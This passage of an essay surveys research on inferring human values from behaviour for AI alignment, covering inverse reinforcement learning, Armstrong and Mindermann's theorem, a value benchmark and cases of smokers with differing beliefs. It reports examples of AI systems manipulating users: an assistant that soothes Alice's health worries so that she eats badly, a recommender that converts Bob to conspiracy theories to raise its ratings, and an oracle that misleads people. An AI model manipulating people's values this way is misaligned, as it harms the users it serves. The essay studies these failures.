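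Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let δ be the gap between how good the labeller believes some action would be and how good she would believe it to be if she had the beliefs that lead to the best trained agent. Let γ be a discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Then:

Performance after training ≥ best achievable performance − δ / (1 − γ)

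If δ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the agent can lose at most 10 units of reward. If γ is 0.99, it can lose up to 100, so the guarantee weakens as distant rewards count for more. The proof also assumes single-step clips, perfectly consistent labels and an agent that learns what to do in each situation separately.

In a simulated world with cliffs, training usually worked best when the labeller had true beliefs about how often the agent moved at random. An agent that never made random moves averaged 7.92 when the labeller knew this, and 3.47 when she assumed that half its moves would be random. When half its moves were random, the agent did slightly better with a labeller who knew this than with one who expected fewer (−7.36 against −8.45). But an agent with 10% random moves did better with a labeller who assumed none (3.11) than with one who knew the true figure (1.47).

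The researchers then asked real people to compare 15 pairs of driving clips, each with one faster drive and one more cautious one. Beforehand, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no video. They recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group, after attention checks and some random removals to balance the groups. They counted only answers given with extreme confidence. Participants who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either.

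Dandekar and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the car's abilities affect people's preferences. This is plausible, but watching a crash might also make someone care more about safety, whoever is driving. Participants who had seen the crash wrote more negatively about the car's skills, but a new concern for safety could still have changed their choices. To test this, the researchers could have shown another group a crash by a different car. If those people also came to prefer cautious driving, beliefs about the original car's abilities would not be the whole explanation.

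Labellers can also be wrong about what they have just seen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding it. The method for the treasure grid would not correct this mistake, because the mistake is about the clip itself. Lang and Forré suggest working out what the person believed she saw and treating her approval as approval of that.

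This can still leave her values uncertain. Suppose she gives 10 points to a video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball and left it undamaged. Grasping might be worth 10 to her and an undamaged ball nothing, or they might be worth 4 and 6. If she gives 4 points to another video, in which she believes the hand grasped the ball and crushed it, the values must be 4 and 6. This holds even if she was mistaken about both videos. Lang and Forré prove that the uncertainty disappears if her beliefs about different videos vary enough. They vary enough if adding and subtracting multiples of the feature combinations she has believed in can produce the true features of anything the machine might do.

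The proof assumes that researchers already know what she believes about each video and which features she cares about. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model can sometimes be enough, and propose using large AI models to build one, but they have not yet tried this. They also mention a model that always fits, in which the only feature is goodness and her score is her belief about how good the video is. On this model, two people who score a video differently always differ in their beliefs rather than their values, much as someone who thinks desires are beliefs about what is good might say. But researchers could use it to train a robot only if they already knew how good each video really was.

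## One pattern of behaviour that fits opposite values

The labeller who misjudged the robot hand still chose sensibly, given what she believed. Most attempts to infer values from behaviour make a similar assumption about how people choose. Without one, any behaviour is compatible with any values.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a system learns by trial and error to score highly on it. That works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but it is hard to write down a reward function for considerate driving. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem the other way round. They took an agent's behaviour to be optimal and looked for the reward functions that would make it so. Later researchers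 usually assume that people are only nearly optimal, and choose better options more often than worse ones:

P(option) ∝ exp(value of the option / σ)

Here σ measures how erratic the person is. If turning left is worth 1 more to her than turning right, she turns left about 73% of the time when σ is 1 and about 88% of the time when σ is 0.5. Economists have used the same formula since the 1980s to estimate people's preferences from the choices they make over time (Rawat and Rust 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A model of this kind correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took on trips left out of its training data, and Google has applied the method to 110 million trips to improve the routes its maps recommend.

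### When the agent chooses well

Even the behaviour of a perfectly rational agent fits more than one reward function. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. But The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward function that is zero everywhere also fits, because every behaviour then earns the same reward.

Other cases are harder to spot. Suppose a walker turns left at a crossroads, crosses a bridge and goes home. A system could add 5 points for turning left and subtract 5 points for whatever he does on the bridge. The two cancel out, so he would behave as before. But if roadworks divert the left turn away from the bridge, he gains the 5 points and never loses them. The system may then predict that he will turn left when he has no reason to.

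*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for agents who follow the formula above in one fixed environment, there are only two sources of ambiguity: adjustments that cancel out like this, and changes to the reward in situations the agent never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no better estimation method could remove the ambiguity, because the data would look the same under either reward function.

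Researchers can get round this by observing the agent in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if the same actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Researchers can also fix some of the rewards in advance. For example, researchers studying readers of serial fiction assumed that giving up on a story had a reward of 0. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

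### A man who always turns left

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops the assumption that the agent chooses well. This makes the ambiguity much worse, and watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily reduce it.

A man who always turns left at a fork may want to go left and choose well, want to go right and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and turn left out of habit.

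| How he chooses | Reward for left | Reward for right | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1 | −1 | Turns left |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 1 | Turns left |
| Turns left whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Turns left |

Each row is a planner–reward pair. The planner, p, is whatever turns a reward function, R, into a policy, π, which is a full description of what the man would do in every situation. A pair fits his behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so the problem isn't a shortage of data. Their first theorem is:

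For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it means that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

A man who always chooses the worst option would not necessarily give himself away by walking into traffic or refusing food, because his choices are bad only by the values that this explanation gives him. If he eats when he is hungry, the explanation is that he would rather starve. Asking him doesn't help either, because answering is also behaviour. If he wants people to understand him and always does the opposite of what he wants, he will tell them that he loves the left road, although he hates it.

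An AI system that tried to help this man could do a lot of harm. Its regret is the difference between the best score it could have achieved on his true reward function and the score it got. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that if the system has no idea which reward function is the true one, then whatever it does, its regret on at least one of them will be at least half the worst possible regret.

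The reason is that for every reward function R there is an opposite one, −R. A high score on one is an equally low score on the other, so the two regrets add up to a fixed amount:

Regret on R + regret on −R = (best on R − score on R) + (score on R − worst on R) = best on R − worst on R

At least one of the regrets must therefore be half of this amount or more. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between best and worst, that gap is the largest possible regret. Suppose the system has to send the man down one of the two roads. The road he wants is worth 1 to him and the other −1. If the system picks left and he wants right, its regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, it scores 0 on average, so its average regret is 1 whichever road he wants, and no method guarantees less.

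This is a worst case, and it includes reward functions that no human has ever had. It would be much less worrying if we had a good reason to think those functions improbable.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists also have endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a policy known as Occam's razor. "He wants to go left" sounds simpler than "he wants to go right and always does the opposite", but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this advantage disappears when explaining all of a person's behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

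Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a woman would do is a million bits long. Any planner–reward pair that fits her also provides a program for her behaviour, since a computer only has to run the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. But a few extra lines of code turn the program for her behaviour into pairs that fit her and explain nothing:

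- She wants nothing, and her planner simply follows her policy.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she would do anyway and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for doing whatever she would do anyway and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

If the extra lines take up 50 bits, these "degenerate" pairs are only 50 bits longer than the program for her behaviour, so no sensible explanation can be much simpler.

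It also costs very little to reverse a sensible explanation. Miriam, who got vaccinated against flu, presumably dreads flu and is fairly good at avoiding what she dreads. Now change the sign of every reward, and have the planner change the signs back before it starts work:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

In this explanation, Miriam wants to catch flu but is extremely bad at catching it. The explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour and takes only a few more bits to describe. An AI system that accepted it would try to help her by infecting her with flu.

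A few extra bits can make a large difference, because on the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit makes an explanation half as likely. If the reversal takes ten bits, the explanation that Miriam longs for flu is about a thousand times less likely than the explanation that she dreads it. But the number of bits depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for doing the opposite of what one wants, the reversed explanation might be the shorter one. Armstrong and Mindermann give the extreme example of a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. They therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like changing a sign are short, though they accept that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. For such languages, they prove that the degenerate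 pairs are close to the simplest and that reversing a pair adds little to its length.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, mainly because it has to specify the size of every human bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate explanations need no such details, because they treat either all of a person's actions as mistakes or none of them.

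This argument is weaker than the rest. The woman's biases affect what she does, so any program that reproduces her behaviour has to produce their effects. If she really has wants and an imperfect way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour may well work by representing both. Each degenerate pair would then contain the sensible explanation and be slightly longer than it. One could similarly put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and leave out the laws of physics, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to those laws.

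But physicists can often run a new experiment to decide between two theories, whereas the woman's policy already includes her response to every experiment. Even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, it is only a few bits shorter than its reversal, and that difference depends on the language chosen to describe them. Banning the three degenerate pairs doesn't help much either, because someone could still apply one pair to half of her life and another to the rest.

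### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with the person's behaviour as the "is" and her reward function as the "ought". The comparison fits when an observer calls an action a mistake, because he is then judging the action by some standard. It fits less well when the question is what a person wants, such as whether Ben wanted tuna, because that looks like an ordinary fact about the person, even if it is hidden.

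Their poker example shows why this matters. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. In this situation the two motives are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. But anyone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether it checks the cards and calls when she is likely to win, or checks Bob's manner and calls when she is likely to lose. So the theorem limits only what an observer can learn from behaviour. He might learn more from her brain, but he would still have to know which activity in it stands for winning, and that is a difficult problem in itself.

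Someone who has only a person's behaviour to go on needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what the person values or what counts as an error. The formula for nearly optimal choice is one of these. Another is that professional tennis players want to win. Economists who assumed this could work out what servers believed about their chances, and argued that the servers' poor choices came from distorted beliefs. Nobody is likely to object to the assumption, but the serves alone don't establish it, because a player who wanted to lose but was bad at it could have served in exactly the same way.

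Most of life has no such obvious goal. Rawat and Rust say there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational. There is also little on how to tell whether such people choose badly because they can't work out the best option or because their beliefs are irrational. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a similar ambiguity in AI systems, whose behaviour only partly reveals how they represent the world. It examines the range of actions a system might take given all the explanations that remain possible, instead of settling on one. This is sensibly cautious, but someone who wants to help Miriam still has to decide whether to offer her a vaccine or a virus.

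In practice, people judge each other irrational all the time, and their judgments often agree. If Ben groans when he opens the can, everyone will say that he picked it up by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. But people may have learned many of these assumptions from one another, as a child learns from her parents what counts as a silly mistake, even though nobody could deduce them from Ben's behaviour alone.

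Agreement also doesn't show that the assumptions are correct, because observers with similar minds tend to make similar errors. And people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers disagree even when they have all the facts, as Parfit and Street did about the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. An AI system that learned from common human judgements might interpret Ben's shopping well, but it would have no common judgement about that man's values to learn from.

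Normative assumptions also determine whether someone's values have changed. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can alter a person's behaviour, for example with drugs. Suppose it gives a man the pill that makes people ecstatic about sorting gravel. One could say that he is as rational as ever and values gravel once he has taken the pill, or that his values are the same as before and the pill stops him from acting on them. Both explanations fit everything he does. Most people would prefer the second, though they would say that Jane's music class had changed what she values. Nothing in either person's behaviour requires them to judge the cases differently, so the difference depends on their view of which influences are legitimate.

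A machine that is nearly sure of the second explanation may still hand over the pill. Suppose its credence in that explanation is 0.99. Without the pill, the man's life is worth 10. With it, his life is worth 9.5 by his ordinary values, and 100 if he really does value gravel after taking it. The expected value of giving him the pill is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4, which is more than 10.

### Separating a value from a surface preference

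A less extreme ambiguity arises when two things a person might care about always occur together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options and who, by coincidence, all specialise in family medicine. An assistant can't determine from these choices alone whether to recommend a surgeon who explains things well or a family doctor who doesn't.

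The researchers tested whether language models' predictions follow the deep value or the surface feature in such cases. Each question began with up to 40 choices that an imaginary user had made between two AI tools. The tool he chose always had the same deep value and the same surface feature. For example, it might avoid harming people and adapt to its user, while the tool he rejected corrected past errors and always behaved the same way. The model then had to predict one more choice, in which the surface features were swapped. One tool avoided harm but always behaved the same way, and the other corrected errors but adapted to its user.

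The deep values were moral duties, such as justice, and social values, such as tradition. The surface features included formal and informal forms of address. The researchers made 400 combinations, set in eight fields such as healthcare and finance, and put 12,000 questions to each of nine models. The table shows how often each model predicted that the user would stick to the deep value. They also ran the test with two other prompts, one with an instruction to reason step by step and one with an instruction to go by the deep value.

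| | Standard prompt | Reasoning step by step | Told to go by the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
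| **All models** | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Chance would give 50%, so every model leaned towards the surface feature. The lean varied between values and almost vanished for tradition (51%). Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family in three of five comparisons. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Showing a model 40 examples instead of a handful made almost no difference. Bayes' rule predicts this, because each example fits both explanations equally well. If a model starts out 70% confident that the user cares about the surface feature, it should still be 70% confident after any number of such examples. So the benchmark mostly measures what the models assume before they see any choices.

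For the same reason, a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model made a mistake. A user who simply likes tools that adapt to him could have made all the same choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict that someone will follow the deep value. Their preference for that prediction is itself a normative assumption, though an attractive one. The models scored only 33% when the prompt told them to go by the value, which is harder to excuse.

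They may have had trouble identifying the value behind the choices, since they did well when the researchers named the values in a separate task. The design may also make the surface features easier to notice, because those come in opposites, such as formal and informal, while avoiding harm and correcting errors are both good and contrast less sharply. People who knew which value the user preferred could predict his choice 91% of the time, but that doesn't show how many would have identified the value from the examples alone.

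On average, pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time. If each model had followed the value on a random 30% of questions, they would have agreed only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58). So the models seem to share some assumptions about what people care about, much as people do, but their agreement is no evidence that those assumptions are right.

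## The smoker with a false belief about smoking

De Font-Reaulx ends his paper on inferring values with the case of a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it will hardly affect his health. Even an AI system that knew exactly what he wanted, and why, would have to decide whether to help him smoke.

The smoker with the false belief, here called Colin, differs from Vera, an invented second smoker who knows the risks in detail. She smokes with the friends she has played cards with for thirty years, and says she would rather have this life than a longer one without it. De Font-Reaulx's formula shows how Colin and Vera differ. It adds what something is worth for its own sake to its expected effects on everything else the person cares about. Suppose smoking really raises the chance of a serious illness by 0.25, and such an illness would be worth −100 to either of them.

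| | Worth of smoking for its own sake | Extra risk the smoker believes in | Value of smoking on that belief | Value given the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin | 10 | 0.01 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 25 = −15 |
| Vera | 40 | 0.25 | 40 − 25 = 15 | 40 − 25 = 15 |

Both ask an assistant to order cigarettes. Judged by his own values, Colin is making a mistake and Vera isn't.

De Font-Reaulx asks whether the AI should prioritize what the person wants now or what he would want if his beliefs were more accurate. An easier option with Colin is to tell him the risk and let him decide again. The question becomes hard if he refuses to believe the AI.

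### What each view advises

Philosophers who disagree about almost everything else in this dispute would agree about Colin. Hume would treat his wish to smoke like the longing for a fruit that turns out to taste bad. Williams would compare him to the man with the petrol. Colin's enjoyment gives him some reason to smoke, but sound deliberation from his own motives would lead him to stop. Street would reach the same verdict because Colin is mistaken about the facts. Peter Railton, whom de Font-Reaulx cites, would agree too, since he proposed in 1986 that a person's good is roughly what they would want for themselves if fully informed. Parfit would add that the illness would be terrible whatever Colin now thinks about it. On all these views, an assistant that orders the cigarettes without comment serves Colin badly.

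They disagree about Vera. Hume could find nothing unreasonable in her preference. Neither could someone who thinks that values are ways of living, which no test can show to be wrong. Street would say that Vera has good reason to smoke if her values are coherent. Williams would want to know whether she has imagined what smoking could do to her. She may know the statistics but never have pictured needing an oxygen cylinder to cross a room. If picturing it would lead her to stop, she already has an internal reason to stop. If it wouldn't, Williams would think it bluff to call her irrational.

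Whether Parfit would find her irrational depends on how she arrived at −100. Pleasure and company are ordinary reasons for doing something, and he doesn't criticise people for what they enjoy. But suppose the illness would be worth −200 to her once it came, and she halves this only because it is thirty years away. Without the discount, smoking is worth 40 − 50 = −10 to her. Parfit would then find her irrational, just as he does the man who counts pain for half as much if it is more than a year away. Nobody could tell from her order whether she is discounting the illness in this way.

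Raz could accept Vera's life as one of many good ones, though presumably because of the friendships and not the smoking. An assistant that took his view might ask her whether she would enjoy the card games as much without cigarettes.

None of this settles what the assistant should do. Parfit could think Vera is irrational and still think the decision is hers, just as her friends can think she is wrong to smoke and still lend her a lighter.

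### Correcting beliefs and leaving values alone

An attractive policy is to correct people's beliefs and leave their values as they are. Colin would stop smoking and Vera would carry on. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) starts from a similar case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A doesn't really help him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to ask for box A, from his volition, which is what he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was. Someone could serve Fred's volition by advising him, opening both boxes so that he can look, or quietly moving the diamond into box A. Colin's assistant has fewer options, because it can't make cigarettes harmless.

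Yudkowsky's full proposal is for a very powerful AI that acts on behalf of all humanity. It would be guided by what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as far as their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky calls the distance of such an extrapolation short if the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, medium if he would need long education and argument first, and long if he would find the result incomprehensible.

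Yudkowsky thinks a friend can safely depart only slightly from what someone says they want, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky is stricter about genies. A genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish, and then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, would not be helping him. An assistant that orders cigarettes after Colin has dismissed its warning seems closer to the friend, because shopkeepers sell cigarettes every day and the harm is slow enough for Colin to change his mind.

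The phrase about the people we wished we were goes further than correcting beliefs. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, if Vera were ashamed of needing cigarettes, her volition might be to stop, but it might not be if she is content with being a smoker.

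This is sensible in the case of murder, but a wish to lose a desire isn't always wiser than the desire itself. A man whose parents taught him that dancing is sinful may wish he didn't love it. An extrapolation that followed his wish would remove one of the better things in his life.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Oracle AI* applies a stricter version of the policy to an AI that only answers questions. Such an oracle might mislead people to achieve its own goals. If its programmers insist on strict accuracy, it may give a useless answer in terms of the positions of atoms. If they judge it by how people react, it may learn to manipulate them. Armstrong suggests requiring it instead to make people's beliefs about the question as accurate as possible while changing their values very little or not at all, along with many other safeguards. He adds that this is a reason to suspect beliefs and values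 will be hard to tell apart, presumably because the solution would otherwise be too easy.

The values held fixed would have to be final ones. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, describes someone who likes chocolates, wants a yellow box because he thinks there are some inside, and loses interest when he finds it empty. An oracle required to preserve his interest in the box would have to lie to him about the chocolates. Similarly, it could preserve Colin's wish to smoke only by hiding the risk.

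### Where the line between belief and value fails

The policy needs a way to decide which of a person's attitudes are beliefs. As with the ice-cream seller's bets, Colin's behaviour alone won't show whether he underestimates the risk or just doesn't care much about his health. In practice the assistant could ask him what he thinks the risk is, and he would probably tell it.

Other attitudes are harder to classify as beliefs or values, even for the person who has them. Vera says that a short, full life is better than a long, careful one. If cognitivism is true, this is a belief, and a system that corrects false beliefs should correct it if it is false. If non-cognitivism is true, it is part of her values and the system should leave it alone. So applying the policy requires taking a position on whether values are beliefs, although the policy is appealing because it seems to avoid such questions.

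People may also not know which of their values are final. One commenter in the forum discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* objects to the example of the two boxes on the grounds that people may never have heard of the diamond, and may value blue boxes only because their ancestors could exchange one for food. Another replied that the point of extrapolation is to untangle such values. But there may be nothing definite to untangle. Vera may have started smoking to make friends, and now like both the friends and the smoking. If she then moved to a town where nobody smoked, it is not obvious what she would want, or that she already has an answer.

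Even a sharp line would leave a problem, because true information can change a final value. Suppose Vera asks Armstrong's oracle what it is like to die of lung disease. A vivid and accurate answer would improve her beliefs, but it might also make her care much more about her old age. A rule against changing her values would push the oracle towards a dull answer, or a vivid one followed by something soothing, and so could discourage one of the best ways of thinking about what to want.

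When a commenter asked whether human values are fixed, Armstrong replied that they have occupied only a small part of the space of possible values, and can be treated as static compared with the changes an AI might cause. That is some comfort to anyone worried about an oracle making people unrecognisable, but it wouldn't protect Vera's love of smoking, since losing it would be a tiny change on this scale.

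Ammann has a more general reason for doubting that values stay fixed. People can't foresee everything, so they sometimes face situations they have no attitude towards, and they can form an attitude only by changing their values. Some new attitudes, like the dislike of scorpions in the bedroom, follow from old values, but Jane's love of the quartet did not.

### If some values are mistaken

A system that doesn't try to change people's values will leave mistaken values uncorrected. If Parfit is right about the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, an assistant that gives him all the facts and then books his operation for a Tuesday has helped him suffer for no good reason. It would also give good advice to the manager who is proud of her lack of mercy. Yudkowsky's proposal might restrain her if she wanted to be kinder, but she has no such wish.

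A system that corrected values would be more dangerous, because its builders would have to decide which values were mistaken. Respectable Victorians would have objected to Vera playing cards on a Sunday, and to a woman smoking at all, for reasons few people now accept. Builders today are probably mistaken about some values too.

But a system can address a mistaken value without overriding it, by giving the person a consideration and letting her judge it. For example, the assistant could ask the manager whether she noticed her colleague crying. This approach assumes that people can recognise good reasons when they hear them. A strict follower of Hume would deny that about final values, but would still have no reason to object to the question.

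### Making people easier to satisfy

A system could also satisfy Colin by changing what he wants, without correcting his belief or giving him anything he wants now. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

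Carroll and colleagues use a second example to show how ordinary training could reward this. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates them, and rates being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next at 100. If the system leaves him alone, count that as 0. Over three steps, the system's score for showing them is:

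−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

So a system that adds up how Bob feels at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it encourages clickbait, which pleases people immediately but loses their trust later.

The obvious remedy is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, which works if he starts out hating conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one and will draw him back in if he begins to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". In the same way, an assistant that served Vera's present values for the rest of her life might discourage her from giving up smoking at sixty.

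They compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count, including a person's final preferences and those he would have developed without the system. All eight either allow objectionable influence or make the system too cautious to be much use. They class Yudkowsky's proposal with those that treat one set of preferences as the correct one, and point out that someone still has to decide which set that is. The most cautious of the eight lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have, which in Bob's case means leaving him alone.

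The cautious rule that protects Bob from conspiracy theories would also stop the system from telling Colin the truth about smoking. Carroll and colleagues allow a person's beliefs and emotions, as well as his preferences, to affect how he evaluates things. Colin values smoking at 9 when he thinks it is nearly harmless, so by that evaluation a warning that makes him stop leaves him worse off. Anyone who wants to allow the warning has to explain why it is acceptable to inform Colin but not to convert Bob.

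We can't find the reason in the numbers alone, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the system instead plays Bob string quartets, which he can't stand at first and then comes to love. The ratings could be the same, but now he resembles Jane, and many people would think the system had done him a favour.

### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Ammann thinks that whether a value change is legitimate depends on how it comes about. One man suspects that he is missing something in jazz and spends weeks listening until he loves it. A woman comes to love it because she has joined a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Only his change seems legitimate, because he directed it himself and could have slowed it down or stopped at any point. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* concludes that AI systems should neither change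 people's values illegitimately nor prevent them from changing legitimately.

This gives a reasonable answer about the two smokers. A system may warn Colin, because he can check what it tells him and ignore it, but it must not soothe him until he stops asking about his cough. It may show Vera what lung disease is like if she wants to know, but it must not wear down her resolve with repeated, well-timed messages, even if she would live longer and thank it afterwards.

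Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point, not a complete theory. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a video service keeps recommending it is an intermediate case, since nobody forced him but he didn't set out to change either. Upbringing is even harder to judge. The woman who values punctuality because her father was strict about it could not have stopped the process at five, yet few people would call her punctuality illegitimate. The test would also forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had a way to back out. One can accept that because the same test forbids worse buttons.

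A legitimate change in values can also be for the worse. A man might come to accept fascism through reading, slowly and freely, with every opportunity to stop. Ammann deliberately bases the distinction on how values change, not on what they become, so a system can use it to decide which methods to avoid, but no one can use it to judge whether the resulting values are better.

### Learning reasons as well as rankings

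A system that records only what Colin and Vera prefer will treat them alike, because both prefer smoking to not smoking. De Font-Reaulx similarly complains that a utility function can represent that Miriam values both being vaccinated and avoiding flu, but not that she values the first *because* of the second.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that most work on aligning AI gives preferences too large a role. That work assumes that people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, that being rational means doing so, and that a well-behaved AI should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking of preferences leaves out. They also argue that an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good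 assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

A good human assistant would presumably tell Colin about the risk and order Vera's cigarettes without lecturing her each week. But people may disagree about whether a good assistant would buy cigarettes. If the negotiations ended in a ban, Vera would lose something she values because other people don't value it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want different systems to follow different standards, so some assistants might still buy her cigarettes. They say their arguments are brief and meant to open up research, not to be decisive.

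Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% neither defined nor described values. The sample was likely to lean towards preferences, because they looked for work that cited four influential papers, three of which are about training AI on human preferences or feedback. They also report that 53% of the papers treated values as static. This figure is much less reliable, because pairs of readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time, compared with about 86% on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles.

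In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI asks models to look beyond their instructions to people's intentions and values, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain why preferences are a poor guide to values. A choice may come from a value, an impulse, social pressure or addiction. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of what others will think. Economists have tried to fix this by counting only fully informed choices, or by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues object that the theory of preferences can't determine what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, so economists have to bring in value judgements from elsewhere. This is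 also a good objection to the policy of correcting beliefs, because it is unclear whether Vera is fully informed once she knows the statistics or only after she has spent a week in a hospice.

Their alternative is to build "thick models of value", which record how a person's values support one another and distinguish them from fads and addictions. One version treats a value as a way of attending, much as Edelman did with the cyclist. With such a model, an assistant asked about health could find out that the user cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible, which would be worth knowing about Vera. But Edelman and colleagues admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

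It also still requires a judgement about what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want their models to pick out what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. Most people would probably attribute Vera's smoking to addiction, and a system that followed them might do so before hearing her reasons. Asking for her reasons is also risky, because people rationalise, as Fred did about Steve. A smoker who has failed to quit has a strong motive to say that she never wanted to quit.

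An assistant could suggest that Vera wear a nicotine patch to her card games for a month. If she stops missing the cigarettes, craving probably explained most of her attachment to them. If she still misses lighting one after a good hand, her own account becomes more plausible. She might also refuse to try the patch, which could be a sign of addiction or just that she is tired of people trying to change her.
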